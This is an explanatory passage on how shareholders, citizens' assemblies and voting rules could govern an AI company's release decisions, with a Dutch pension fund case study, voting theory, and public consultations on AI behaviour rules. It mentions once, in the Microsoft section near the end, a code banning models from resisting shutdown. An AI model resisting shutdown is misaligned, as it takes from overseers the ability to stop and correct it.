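A common objection is that people drawn at random don't know enough to decide. Hart and colleagues reply that members would decide only questions of value, such as whether to accept a slightly lower return so that animals suffer less at slaughter, and would leave the estimates to experts. At France's citizens' convention on climate, economists argued for a carbon tax. The members rejected it as unfair to poorer people, but took experts' advice on renovating homes and eating less meat.

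Hart and colleagues also point to juries, which agreed with judges 75% of the time in a classic study. That is mildly reassuring, but a jury hears from two sides, each with a lawyer and a strong reason to expose the other's errors. An assembly hears from opposing sides like these only if someone arranges it.

Interested companies might also try to capture an assembly. Its members would be harder to bribe than politicians, since they can stay anonymous, they have no career in office to protect, and few have expertise that a company might later pay for. These protections do less against slanted information. Whoever picks the speakers can steer an assembly without bribing anyone, so it matters that the members pick them in this design.

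### An assembly at a Dutch pension fund

The best evidence on how this works with real money comes from Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a pension fund that manages about €30 billion for more than a million people, who have to belong to it and can't move their pensions elsewhere. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fund held an assembly in 2024 and then put one of the assembly's recommendations to a binding vote of the wider membership.

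The fund invited 20,000 randomly chosen members and offered €360 plus travel and childcare. Only 154, fewer than 1%, expressed interest. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such draws, selected 53 who resembled the membership in age, gender and income, and the Dutch population in whether they put the environment or the economy first. Forty-nine came. Money played some part here too, since the average size of people's pensions helped determine how seats were split between current and former contributors. Quotas don't account for unmeasured traits that make some people more likely to volunteer.

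The members met in Utrecht for three full days over three weeks. Many knew very little at the start, and in earlier focus groups members had been unaware that the fund invested their contributions. On the first day, experts explained pensions and sustainable investing, and the members voted on which other topics they wanted to hear about. Speakers covered seven of those topics on the second day. On the third day, members wrote 49 recommendations and voted on each in private.

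| Members' views on sustainable investing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Want the fund to do more of it | 23.8% | 62.8% |
| Have no opinion on that | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| Expect it to do more good than ordinary investing | 56.1% | 90.7% |
| Expect it to lower returns | 9.8% | 20.9% |
| Would risk a lower pension for it, on principle | 34.9% | 9.3% |
| Would risk a lower pension for it, if it has a real effect | 20.9% | 44.2% |

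The last two rows add up to 24 of the 43 members (55.8%) before and 23 (53.5%) after. About as many members as before were willing to give up money, but their reasons had changed. Many had at first refused to invest in harmful companies whether or not refusing achieved anything, but later considered what it would achieve. Bauer and colleagues suspect that people fall back on simple rules when the consequences are too hard to work out. In support, they find that the members who learned the most were the most likely to change their reasoning. A year later, 30 of the 43 answered again, and most gave the same reason as at the end of the assembly.

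In terms of the AI example, the members seem to have kept roughly the same λ while learning what their money would buy. The comparison is loose because the survey asked whether they would accept a lower pension, not how much lower, and a group of 43 is too small to reveal a modest change.

The speakers may also have influenced what members came to believe. One worked for an advisory board that promotes impact investing, which the assembly later recommended. But an academic panel helped choose the speakers for balance, and members thought the speakers favored sustainable investing no more than other members did. Still, unlike the deliberative polls pioneered by the political scientist James Fishkin, the assembly had no control group, so it is unknown what the same people would have concluded after hearing other speakers. Bauer and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

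### The vote of the wider membership

The assembly wanted the fund to raise its impact investing from 1% of its assets to 10%. Impact investing here meant lending to unlisted firms for projects with a social or environmental aim as well as a financial one. The recommendation passed with 52.4%, although 85% had favoured some expansion in a survey the same day. Because the expansion could lower everybody's pension, the board decided to ask the other members too. Before asking them, it capped the possible expansion at 5%, citing its fiduciary duty.

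In May and June 2025 the fund emailed all of the roughly 220,000 members for whom it had a valid address. It asked them whether to stop impact investing, keep it at 1%, or expand it to between 2% and 5%, and promised to carry out whichever option got the most votes. Before voting, members read that impact investing might bring lower returns than the market and higher risk, which could affect their pensions. They also read that 5% of the fund came to about €1.5 billion, or €15 of each person's monthly contributions.

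A total of 13,691 people took part. After Bauer and colleagues adjusted the results to match the membership, 41.5% voted to expand, 31.3% to keep the level unchanged and 13.2% to stop, while 14.0% had no opinion. Their headline figure of 47.9% for expansion excludes people with no opinion.

The board kept its promise. Impact Investor's *Pensioenfonds Detailhandel grows impact focus from 1% to 5%* (2025) reported that the fund would increase its impact investments from about €300 million to as much as €1.5 billion. European Pensions' *Pensioenfonds Detailhandel to lift impact-investing allocation to €1.5bn* quoted board member Ernst Hagen: "We promised in advance that we would follow the participants' choice". By the time of Pensioenfonds Detailhandel's progress report to members, *Deelnemersdialoog* (2026), the fund had started selecting the new investments. As another result of the assembly,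 it had also decided to sell its holdings in the worst violators of human rights.

The commitment to follow the vote was firm, but the vote is a less reliable measure of what members want. Only 6.1% of those emailed responded, so even a binding vote on people's own pensions did not overcome rational apathy. The voters were 17 years older than the average member, and just over half were retired, compared with 13% of the membership. Bauer and colleagues corrected for age, income, gender and membership status, but such corrections cannot account for non-voters who share those characteristics with voters and hold different views.

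It is also unclear whether most voters understood the cost. Bauer and colleagues point out that 50.9% of those with an opinion expected impact investing to reduce their pension. But 41.8% of voters had no opinion on this, so only about three in ten of all voters expected a smaller pension.

The experiment also affected the result. Before voting, 60% of participants learned that 85% of a group of fellow members wanted to expand impact investing. Half of them heard that the group had deliberated for three days, which raised support for expansion by 8.6 percentage points. The other half heard only that the figure came from a 15-minute survey, which was also true, and their support rose by 7.6 points. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so voters seem to have followed their peers without caring much how those peers had reached their view.

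Across all voters, this information added about five points to the vote for expansion, which won by about ten. If everyone the information swayed would otherwise have voted to keep the level unchanged, expansion would have had almost no lead without it. The counting rule also helped expansion win, since the members who wanted to keep or end impact investing slightly outnumbered those who wanted more of it.

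The pensions magazine IPE reported that members across the political spectrum supported an increase, which describes the assembly better than the vote. Among voters who had not seen the assembly's result, 51.4% of those on the left and 26.8% of those on the right chose expansion. Learning about the assembly raised support by 10.8 points on the left and 7.0 on the right, so the gap between them did not narrow.

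All this comes from one fund, one country and one topic, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge. Nest, a workplace pension scheme that the British government set up, has also held a members' assembly. In 2025, seven Norwegian non-profits brought together 56 citizens to discuss how the country should use its oil fund. Irish assemblies have a longer record, and voters approved same-sex marriage and legal abortion in referendums after assemblies had considered them. An assembly's conclusions can therefore match what the public wants, at least on questions that most people had already thought about.

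### Letting an AI vote for each investor

Another proposal would overcome rational apathy by sparing investors the work. Each investor would have an AI proxy, trained on their preferences, that would read every shareholder proposal and vote accordingly. Proxies could easily handle the ballots of 500 companies, and they would represent every investor instead of a sample.

But a proxy can only learn preferences that people already have. Two thirds of the Dutch assembly began with no opinion on how sustainably the fund should invest, and most of those who started with a fixed principle had dropped it three weeks later. A proxy trained on their first answers would have represented them badly. Training a proxy also takes some effort, and 98% of the investors Vanguard offered a choice didn't even pick from a list. A proxy could instead infer people's preferences from what they buy or how they vote,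 but then its designer would decide what counts as a preference. In a vote about an AI company, that designer might be the company or a rival. Proxies look more useful for applying guidelines that people have already thought through.

### An assembly on an AI company's release decision

An index fund's assembly would have little influence over an AI company. Shareholder proposals of this kind only advise a company's managers, who take them seriously because funds can vote against directors. That threat is weak at Anthropic, where a trust generally elects most of the board. A company that wanted an assembly's view on releasing a model would have to convene one itself. The $1.1 million cost would be trivial compared with the $5 billion at stake in the hypothetical company's decision.

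Time is a bigger problem. The Dutch fund announced the new investments 21 months after the assembly's first day, and even the two-weekend design needs a month between meetings. An AI company can't recruit a new assembly for every model, but it could ask one assembly each year for a guideline like the $100 a ton for carbon emissions. The members would in effect choose λ, and the invented company would test its model if they set λ above 5/8.

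Setting λ in advance would keep it independent of the risk estimate. Members also wouldn't need to see confidential test results, which could move the share price. Hart and colleagues would have members promise not to trade on inside information and disclose their trades. Those rules would matter more if an assembly had to judge a specific release.

Members would still need to know what kinds of accident are possible and how reliable the estimates are, and the company holds much of that knowledge. Their committee would therefore need the right to call outside evaluators, former employees and critics, and to report publicly if the company refused to answer a question. Hart and colleagues suggest that a person or an AI could moderate the small groups. An AI company's assembly should use human moderators, or at least avoid using the company's own model.

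The company would also lose one of the safeguards against self-selection, because members couldn't choose the topic. An invitation to discuss AI risk would attract people already worried or enthusiastic about AI, so it would be more important than in a fund's assembly to survey the whole pool first and set quotas for opinions on AI.

Who is in the pool matters more than any of this. People who own no part of the company have no chance of a seat, however large the assembly is. To include them, the company could hold a separate assembly drawn from the public in several countries, with one ticket per person. This is feasible, at least online. In 2023, Meta recruited 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI should deal with its users.

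If members voted on a particular release instead of a guideline, the company would have to decide which option needs more than 60% of the votes. Suppose 55% of the pool want the model tested. If testing needs more than 60%, an assembly of 150 has about a 9% chance of choosing it, and otherwise the company releases the model. If release needs more than 60%, the assembly has almost no chance of approving it, and the company tests. The same opinions would usually lead to opposite decisions, depending on which option is the default.

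## Combining conflicting views into one decision

A simple majority vote works well when an assembly has only two options. *Improving on Simple Majority Voting by Alternative Voting Mechanisms* (Goeree, Louis and Zhang, 2019) points out that it is easy to run, gives everyone equal power and encourages people to vote sincerely. For example, if the options are to test a model or release it, a member who wants the AI company to test it can only make that outcome less likely by voting for release.

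Boards usually have more than two options. For example, the AI company could give the model to a few business partners immediately and to everyone else after six months of testing. Suppose an assembly of 150 people splits into three equal blocs over this *limited release*.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release now | Limited release | Wait |
| B | Limited release | Wait | Release now |
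| C | Wait | Release now | Limited release |

Bloc C fears that a few partners would gain an advantage over everyone else. If anyone gets the model before testing ends, C would prefer that everyone get it.

The 100 members of A and C prefer releasing now to a limited release. The 100 members of A and B prefer a limited release to waiting, and the 100 members of B and C prefer waiting to releasing now. Whichever option the company chooses, two thirds of the assembly prefer one of the others. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a *voting cycle*. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785.

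A chair who needs a decision could hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third. Releasing now beats a limited release, a limited release beats waiting, and waiting beats releasing now, so the option held back for the second vote always wins. For example, if the first vote is between releasing now and a limited release, releasing now wins and then loses to waiting. The chair can therefore choose the result by choosing the order.

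Members can counter this by voting insincerely. Under the first of these orders, A ends up with waiting, its last choice. If A's members voted for the limited release in the first vote, that option would win and then beat waiting. But they would need to know how the other blocs rank the options, and their votes would no longer show what they want.

### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet five modest-looking conditions. The theorem covers procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. If there are more than two options and a finite number of people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no such procedure satisfies all of the following:

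- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever anyone else wants.
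- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow wanted the first condition because a group often has to choose its procedure before it knows what its members want. The second prevents the order in which the group considers the options from affecting the result. Spurious unanimity is a reason to doubt weak Pareto, which otherwise looks hard to dispute. Non-dictatorship prevents the company from simply adopting its chief executive's ranking. Independence means that the group's ranking of releasing now against waiting can't change just because people change their minds about a limited release.

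Majority voting on each pair of options meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails given the three blocs' rankings. Other rules fail a different condition. The *Borda count* gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers often apply this rule unknowingly when they train AI models on people's preferences.

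Suppose five members give three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their last. Three of them rank the limited release first, releasing now second and waiting last. The other two reverse the first two options. The limited release wins by 13 points to 12. But if those two members move the limited release to last place on their ballots, it drops to 11 points and releasing now wins. Every member still ranks the two leading options in the same order relative to each other, so the Borda count violates independence. It also lets the two members get their first choice by misreporting their views.

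Another way out is to relax social ordering so that the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to oligarchy, in which some members of the group get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can block any change they oppose.

Arrow's theorem assumes that a procedure must work for every conceivable combination of preferences, a condition called unrestricted domain. A company has to deal only with the combinations its stakeholders might really have, and Arrow himself thought the condition was sometimes too much to ask. If people are dividing a pie and each is known to want the largest possible slice, for instance, the procedure doesn't need to work for people who want less. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to mean that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea,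 which is a lot to conclude from a result that depends on unrestricted domain.

### When preferences lie on a line

Majority voting produces no cycles among people who differ only in how much they care about harm. Suppose the limited release would earn the AI company $13 billion and carry half the risk of a full one.

| | Release now | Limited release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $15 billion | $13 billion | $10 billion |
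| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Expected harm to others | $8 billion | $4 billion | $0 |
| Total surplus | $7 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |

In Hart and Zingales's 2017 model, a shareholder scores each option as its profit minus its expected harm multiplied by λ, the weight that shareholder gives to harm. Shareholders with a λ below 0.5 prefer to release now, and those above 0.75 prefer to wait. Those in between prefer the limited release, which no shareholder ranks last.

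Such preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning the options can be put in a line so that, on either side of their favourite, each person likes options less the further away they are. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the *median voter*, who has as many people's favourites on one side as on the other. An assembly of 150 has an even number of voters, but it can break ties by adding an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking.

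If the median λ is 0.7, the shareholders choose a limited release, but they would choose to wait if the only other option were releasing now. The board therefore has a reason to put a limited release on the ballot if it wants some revenue early, and to leave it off if it wants to wait.

The method of counting votes can also change which option wins. In the Dutch pension fund's vote on impact investing, expansion won while its opponents split between staying at 1% and stopping. If everyone who wanted to stop preferred staying at 1% to expanding, the median voter wanted no change, and staying at 1% would have beaten expansion in a direct vote by about 52% to 48%.

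The three blocs' rankings don't fit any such line, because each option is some bloc's last choice, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options last. Bloc C's ranking causes the problem, because C cares about the partners' advantage as well as about accidents. If the company addressed the concern about advantage, perhaps by giving early access only to independent safety testers, C might rank waiting first, the limited release second and releasing now last. The limited release would then beat each of the others by 100 votes to 50.

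Discussion can have a similar effect if it leads people to see the options as more or less of the same thing. A 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. This is another reason to let an assembly talk before it votes, though discussion can also raise new concerns, such as C's.

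### Several issues and control of the agenda

Timing and access are separate issues, and a vote on several issues at once usually has no stable winner, even if everyone has a clear favourite on each. The simplest example is dividing money. Suppose three groups vote on how to divide $9 million of research grants. An equal split gives each group $3 million, but two groups can outvote the third and take $4.5 million each. The third group can then offer one of them $5 million and keep $4 million for itself. Any division can lose to another in the same way.

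McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when several issues are at stake, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Whoever designs the series can even use it to reach a policy that everyone thinks is worse than some alternative. Before this result, the economist Gordon Tullock had expected majority-vote cycles to stay within a small range of policies and so to matter little, as Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* recounts.

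Adding one more option is enough to make this happen to the three blocs. Suppose the company could also test for twelve months. The second six months would cost money without making the model safer, so everyone ranks this option just below waiting six months.

| Vote | Winner | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Wait six months or limited release | Limited release | A and B |
| Limited release or release now | Release now | A and C |
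| Release now or wait twelve months | Wait twelve months | B and C |

The company waits twelve months, although every member would have preferred six. Each vote was fair and had a clear majority.

Such manipulation is harder in practice than in theory. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that majority votes move policy towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Members who saw where the votes above were leading could also stop them by voting insincerely. Still, the centre of opinion can include several very different release plans, and whoever writes the agenda can choose among them.

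At most companies that person works for the board. Hart and Zingales would also let shareholders propose votes if holders of perhaps 5% of the shares agreed, a threshold meant to keep out frivolous proposals. Savers own 20% of the invented company through their funds, so a quarter of its five million savers would have to sign, while one investor with a 5% stake could propose a vote alone. An assembly could instead write its own list of options and draw the order of votes by lot. It could also vote on timing and access separately. The median position would then usually win each vote, but C's members would have to vote on timing without knowing who would get early access.

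### Counting how much people care

Majority rule also ignores strength of preference, even when there are only two options. Suppose a company has 100 shareholders with equal stakes. Releasing the model now is worth $10 to each of 60 of them, and waiting is worth $30 to each of the other 40. Release wins 60 to 40, although it is worth $600 in total and waiting is worth $1,200.

Goeree and colleagues explain that the median voter's preference decides a majority vote, but the average preference determines which option is worth more in total. If strengths of preference follow a bell curve centred on zero, majority rule picks the option worth less in total about 21% of the time in a large electorate. In many of these cases the two options are worth nearly the same, so the losses are smaller than that figure suggests. By their formula, majority rule achieves about 80% of the possible gain over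 tossing a coin.

*Quadratic voting* tries to capture the rest by letting people buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9, and people can buy fractions of a vote. Suppose everyone thinks that each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by an amount p. Someone who values winning at u dollars buys v votes to make

puv − v²

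as large as possible, which means buying v = pu/2. People who care three times as much therefore buy three times as many votes. At a flat price per vote they would have no reason to stop there, and the person who cared most could keep buying until the result was safe.

If p is 2 percentage points, each of the 60 buys a tenth of a vote for 1 cent, and each of the 40 buys three tenths for 9 cents. Waiting wins 12 votes to 6. The company collects $4.20 and returns it equally, so each loser gets back 4.2 cents after spending 1 cent. That net gain of 3.2 cents does little to compensate them for losing something worth $10.

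The result depends on everyone having the same estimate of p. If the 60 thought each vote was twice as powerful as the 40 did, the vote would be tied. It also depends on people being right about what they want. Someone may value waiting at $30 because they greatly overestimate the chance of an accident, and quadratic voting counts that mistake as a strong preference.

### Quadratic voting in companies

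*Quadratic Voting as Efficient Corporate Governance*, by the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, proposes this system for companies. Shares would no longer carry votes. Instead, anyone interested in a decision, such as a merger, could buy votes on it in secret, though collusion would be illegal. The money spent on votes would go to the company and so eventually to its shareholders. Someone with more than 1% of the shares would get back only 1% of what they spent, because otherwise the largest owners would mostly be paying themselves.

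*Quadratic Vote Buying, Square Root Voting, and Corporate Governance* (Posner and Weyl, 2013) also describes a simpler version in which each shareholder's votes equal the square root of their number of shares. If each group's shares are spread evenly among its members, the five million savers who own 20% of the AI company would have about 92% of the votes, because the other 10,000 shareholders have much larger holdings. Those shareholders could regain votes by dividing their shares among friends, as shareholders did in the nineteenth century.

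Posner and Weyl want their system to stop managers and large shareholders from enriching themselves at other owners' expense, but it would be much less useful for protecting outsiders. In the 2017 model, the financial investors who hold 60% of the AI company have a λ of 0.2, and releasing now instead of waiting is worth $2.04 billion to them. Waiting is worth $280 million to the founders and employees and $120 million to the savers. Release wins by about five to one, compared with three to two under one share, one vote, because the people who want to wait prefer it only slightly.

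Bystanders could also buy votes, but $8 billion of expected harm spread over the world's 8 billion people is only $1 each, and few people would study an AI company's release plans over $1. A rival that would profit from the delay has a much stronger reason to buy votes.

Unequal wealth distorts the result even among shareholders. Suppose the 40 who want to wait are poorer than the 60, and each would pay only $10 for what a richer person would pay $30 for. Each of the 40 then buys a tenth of a vote, and release wins by 6 votes to 4.

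*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes to remedy this by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend instead of money. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four issues. This works only if the ballot has more than one issue. If it covers only the release date, everyone spends all their credits on that, and release wins by 60 to 40 again. Suppose the ballot also covers the dividend, and the 60 care so much about it that each spends only 36 credits, or six votes, on the release date. If the other 40 still spend all their credits on the release date, waiting wins by 400 votes to 360. The choice of issues can therefore decide the result, which gives power back to whoever writes the ballot.

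Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting. A person who would spend $10,000 on 100 votes could instead buy ten votes for $100 and give 99 friends $100 each to do the same. The group would then have 1,000 votes for the same $10,000. Goeree and colleagues report Weyl's reply that a conspiracy must be large to matter in a large electorate, that its members would be tempted to cheat one another, and that other voters would react to it.

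This is less reassuring for companies, where a few big funds vote together every year. Two voters with equal budgets who care about different issues can each spend half their credits on the other's issue, which gives both issues about 41% more votes than if each voter had spent everything on their own. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) argues that such deals are more likely when the same people vote repeatedly, because anyone who cheats loses the other's help in future votes. A new assembly every year would make these deals harder to sustain.

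Quadratic voting has done well in the laboratory. In experiments by Goeree and Zhang, it lost 7% of the possible benefit in groups of three and 13% in groups of eleven, while majority voting lost 22% and 28%. After trying both, 18 of the 20 larger groups chose to keep quadratic voting. Participants said they liked the cash refund and felt they had more control. But they knew exactly how much each result was worth to them, which nobody voting on an AI release would know.

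A test on real political questions had more modest results. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) asked 647 Californians about four proposals for the state ballot. They had about half of them use a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which each person chose between four ordinary votes and fewer, heavier ones. In theory, 24% of this group should have put everything into a single heavy vote, but 40% did. All four proposals had the same outcome as under majority rule.

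Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from the answers. Quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible gain over choosing at random, and majority rule 94%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A minority won at least one of the four votes in about 30% of the simulations, and in 31% of those cases people were worse off overall than under majority rule. The evidence supports quadratic voting as a way for an assembly to decide which issues matter most to its members, but gives little reason to let shareholders buy votes on a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

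### Rules for grave risks

None of these rules treats a dangerous option differently from a safe one. The table compares them with four rules that do, using the shareholder groups from the earlier vote count. Financial investors hold 60% of the shares and want to release now. Savers hold 20% and, with a λ of 0.7, prefer the limited release. Founders and employees hold the other 20% and want to wait.

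| Rule | What the company does | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of shares | Releases now | Large investors |
| Majority of people | Limited release | Savers, who are most numerous |
| Quadratic voting by shareholders | Releases now | Those with most money at stake |
| 60% of shares for a limited release, 75% for a full one | Limited release | Those who prefer to wait |
| Veto for bystanders' representatives | Waits | People who bear the risk |
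| Bargaining, if bystanders may refuse | Waits | Those who can afford to refuse |
| Risk limit of 0.6%, then majority of shares | Limited release | Whoever sets the limit |

A *supermajority* rule can demand more support for riskier options. A full release falls short of 75% because only the financial investors want it, but the limited release gets 80% because the savers support it too. The rule makes sense because nobody can reverse an accident, whereas if the company waits unnecessarily, it loses $5 billion but can still release the model later.

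High thresholds also prevent cycles. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so three options can't form one if each needs more than two thirds of the vote to beat another. But high thresholds favour the default, as the investor assembly's 60% threshold does. Anyone with just over a quarter of the shares could block a full release and might demand something in return for giving way. Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* criticises supermajorities and similar devices for leading to problems like gridlock and corruption.

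A *veto* takes this further by letting one group block an option alone. If representatives of the people at risk had a veto, they would have no reason to accept even the limited release, since the people they represent would bear $4 billion of expected harm and gain nothing. A veto would be less obstructive if it covered only accidents above a certain size or lasted only a few months. Giving every group a veto would make the default hard to change. For example, if the default were to release now, the financial investors could block any delay.

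*Bargaining* softens a veto by letting those who want a release pay those who could block it. Releasing now earns $5 billion more than waiting but does $8 billion of expected harm, so the owners can't offer bystanders enough to make up for it. Nor can they for the limited release, which earns $3 billion more than waiting and does $4 billion of expected harm. If better safeguards cut the limited release's risk to 0.25%, its expected harm would fall to $2 billion. The owners could then pay bystanders $2.5 billion, and each side would be $500 million better off.

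Who pays depends on who has the right to refuse. If the company were free to release the model, bystanders would have to pay it to wait, and the free-rider problem would return. Bargaining also favours people who can do well without a deal, and poor people may accept a danger for a sum that a rich person would refuse. Paying people in advance also can't fully compensate those who later die in the accident.

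The last rule excludes any option above a fixed risk limit, then lets a majority choose among the rest, much as safety regulators let firms run their plants as they like within legal limits. A limit of 0.6% rules out releasing now, and the financial investors and savers then choose the limited release over waiting. The same limit would end the three blocs' cycle, because only two options would remain and the limited release would win by 100 votes to 50.

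Under this rule, whoever sets the limit has most of the power. A limit of 0.4% makes the company wait, which produces the larger total surplus, while a limit of 1% makes no difference. Managers would also still have a reason to underestimate the risk. Even so, this rule looks like the best of the four for the AI company, provided that people outside the company set the limit and check the estimate. It protects bystanders without letting them block every release, and it lets shareholders decide how to make money within the limit.

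### Whether disagreement is a reason to pursue profit

Because of these problems with voting, Hart and Zingales concede that when shareholders' social preferences differ widely, market value might be justified as a *second-best* objective, the best available when the ideal is out of reach. A board that considered only market value would release the model now, without a vote that anyone could manipulate, and investors would know what to expect. Hart and Zingales can't rule this argument out, but they think that without evidence for it, companies should pursue shareholder welfare.

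Whether voting gives a stable answer depends more on the kind of disagreement than on the amount. If shareholders have values of λ anywhere from 0 to 1 but all worry about the same harm, their preferences are single-peaked and voting gives a stable answer. It can fail to do so when they worry about different things. An AI company's shareholders might disagree about accidents, military contracts, lost jobs and the power of its largest customers, and a release plan that looks moderate on one of these issues may be extreme on another.

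The available evidence is only indirect. Much of the disagreement among the three largest American fund managers fits a single scale, with Vanguard at one end and State Street at the other, but those votes were the managers', not the savers'. The split between left and right at the Dutch pension fund was also about how much of one thing to do. The Californian simulations suggest that majority voting does reasonably well when people vote on each question separately. A more direct test would be to ask a company's shareholders to rank complete release plans and see how often majority preferences form a cycle.

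Shareholders don't always agree about profit either. Hart and Zingales mention that a General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher wages. Similarly, some of an AI company's shareholders will use its model or compete with it for work. These conflicts are probably small for most people with diversified savings, so profit is still easier to agree on than ethics.

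But a voting cycle is a poor reason to choose profit. In the assembly of three blocs, a board that pursued market value would give bloc A its first choice, although two thirds of the members would rather wait. The argument for profit as a second-best objective is more convincing for routine decisions about prices or office leases, where shareholders mostly want the same thing and outsiders have little to lose.

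## Turning public views into rules for the AI model

The AI company can pass its stakeholders' views on to the model by writing rules into the behaviour document or by learning a training reward from people's ratings of the model's answers. Anyone can read a written rule and argue with it, but somebody has to interpret it in every case its writers didn't foresee. Ratings concern particular cases, but the reward learned from them consists of many numbers that nobody can read.

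Developers often combine written principles with training on comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and these comparisons train a reward model much as human ratings would. When two principles favour different answers, the training must balance them, as it must when two raters disagree.

### Asking the public for rules

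In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The participants resembled the country in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, and produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Polis also sorts people by how they vote, and it sorted these participants into two groups. The organisers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers.

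About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Saffron Huang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion. Anthropic kept its own constitution but added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, when it trained Claude 3.

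So ordinary people can supply a text that works about as well as a company's. The experiment is less useful for learning how to handle disagreement, because the organisers left out the statements that divided the two groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. Anthropic has since questioned many more people, including the 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users mentioned earlier, but mostly about their hopes and fears for AI rather than the rules a model should follow.

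In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of principles. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which the researchers had picked because people might reasonably want different things from the answers. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

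The researchers compared these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour document, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences and could have agreed with participants even where the Model Spec was vague.

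The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The automated method could handle responses from far more people but missed some things. For example, only the researcher worked out that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

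OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. Its staff considered dangers that participants could not see when they compared four answers to one prompt. An answer tailored to persuade one voter may look harmless, but a rule permitting such answers could allow political manipulation on a huge scale. Likewise, participants could approve of erotica without having to think about children's safety or users' emotional dependence. These are good reasons for a review, but the review also gives OpenAI the last word on the subjects where the public disagreed with it. OpenAI adds that it is less likely to adopt public proposals for rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially rules that developers and users cannot override.

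OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views. The main test was whether an amendment improved agreement between rankings, which is evidence about the document. A model trained on it might still behave differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in.

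Microsoft wrote its rules before asking the public for comments. On 14 September 2026, it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and took the company five to six months to write (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Its red lines, which neither users nor business customers can override, include bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and on resisting shutdown (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The public had six weeks to comment. Microsoft intends to revise the code in response and use it to guide its models from 2027.

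| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Members of the public who chose to comment |
| What they did | Proposed statements and voted on them | Ranked answers | Commented on a draft |
| Who turned this into rules | The organisers | Researchers and AI models, then internal reviewers | Microsoft |

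An open consultation can bring in an objection the company never thought of, but it is a poor measure of how many people share it. People with strong views or a financial interest are the most likely to read 37 pages, and an open consultation has no quotas, like those of an investor assembly, to correct for that. In all three cases the company also decided what to do with the answers.

### How training on ratings becomes a vote

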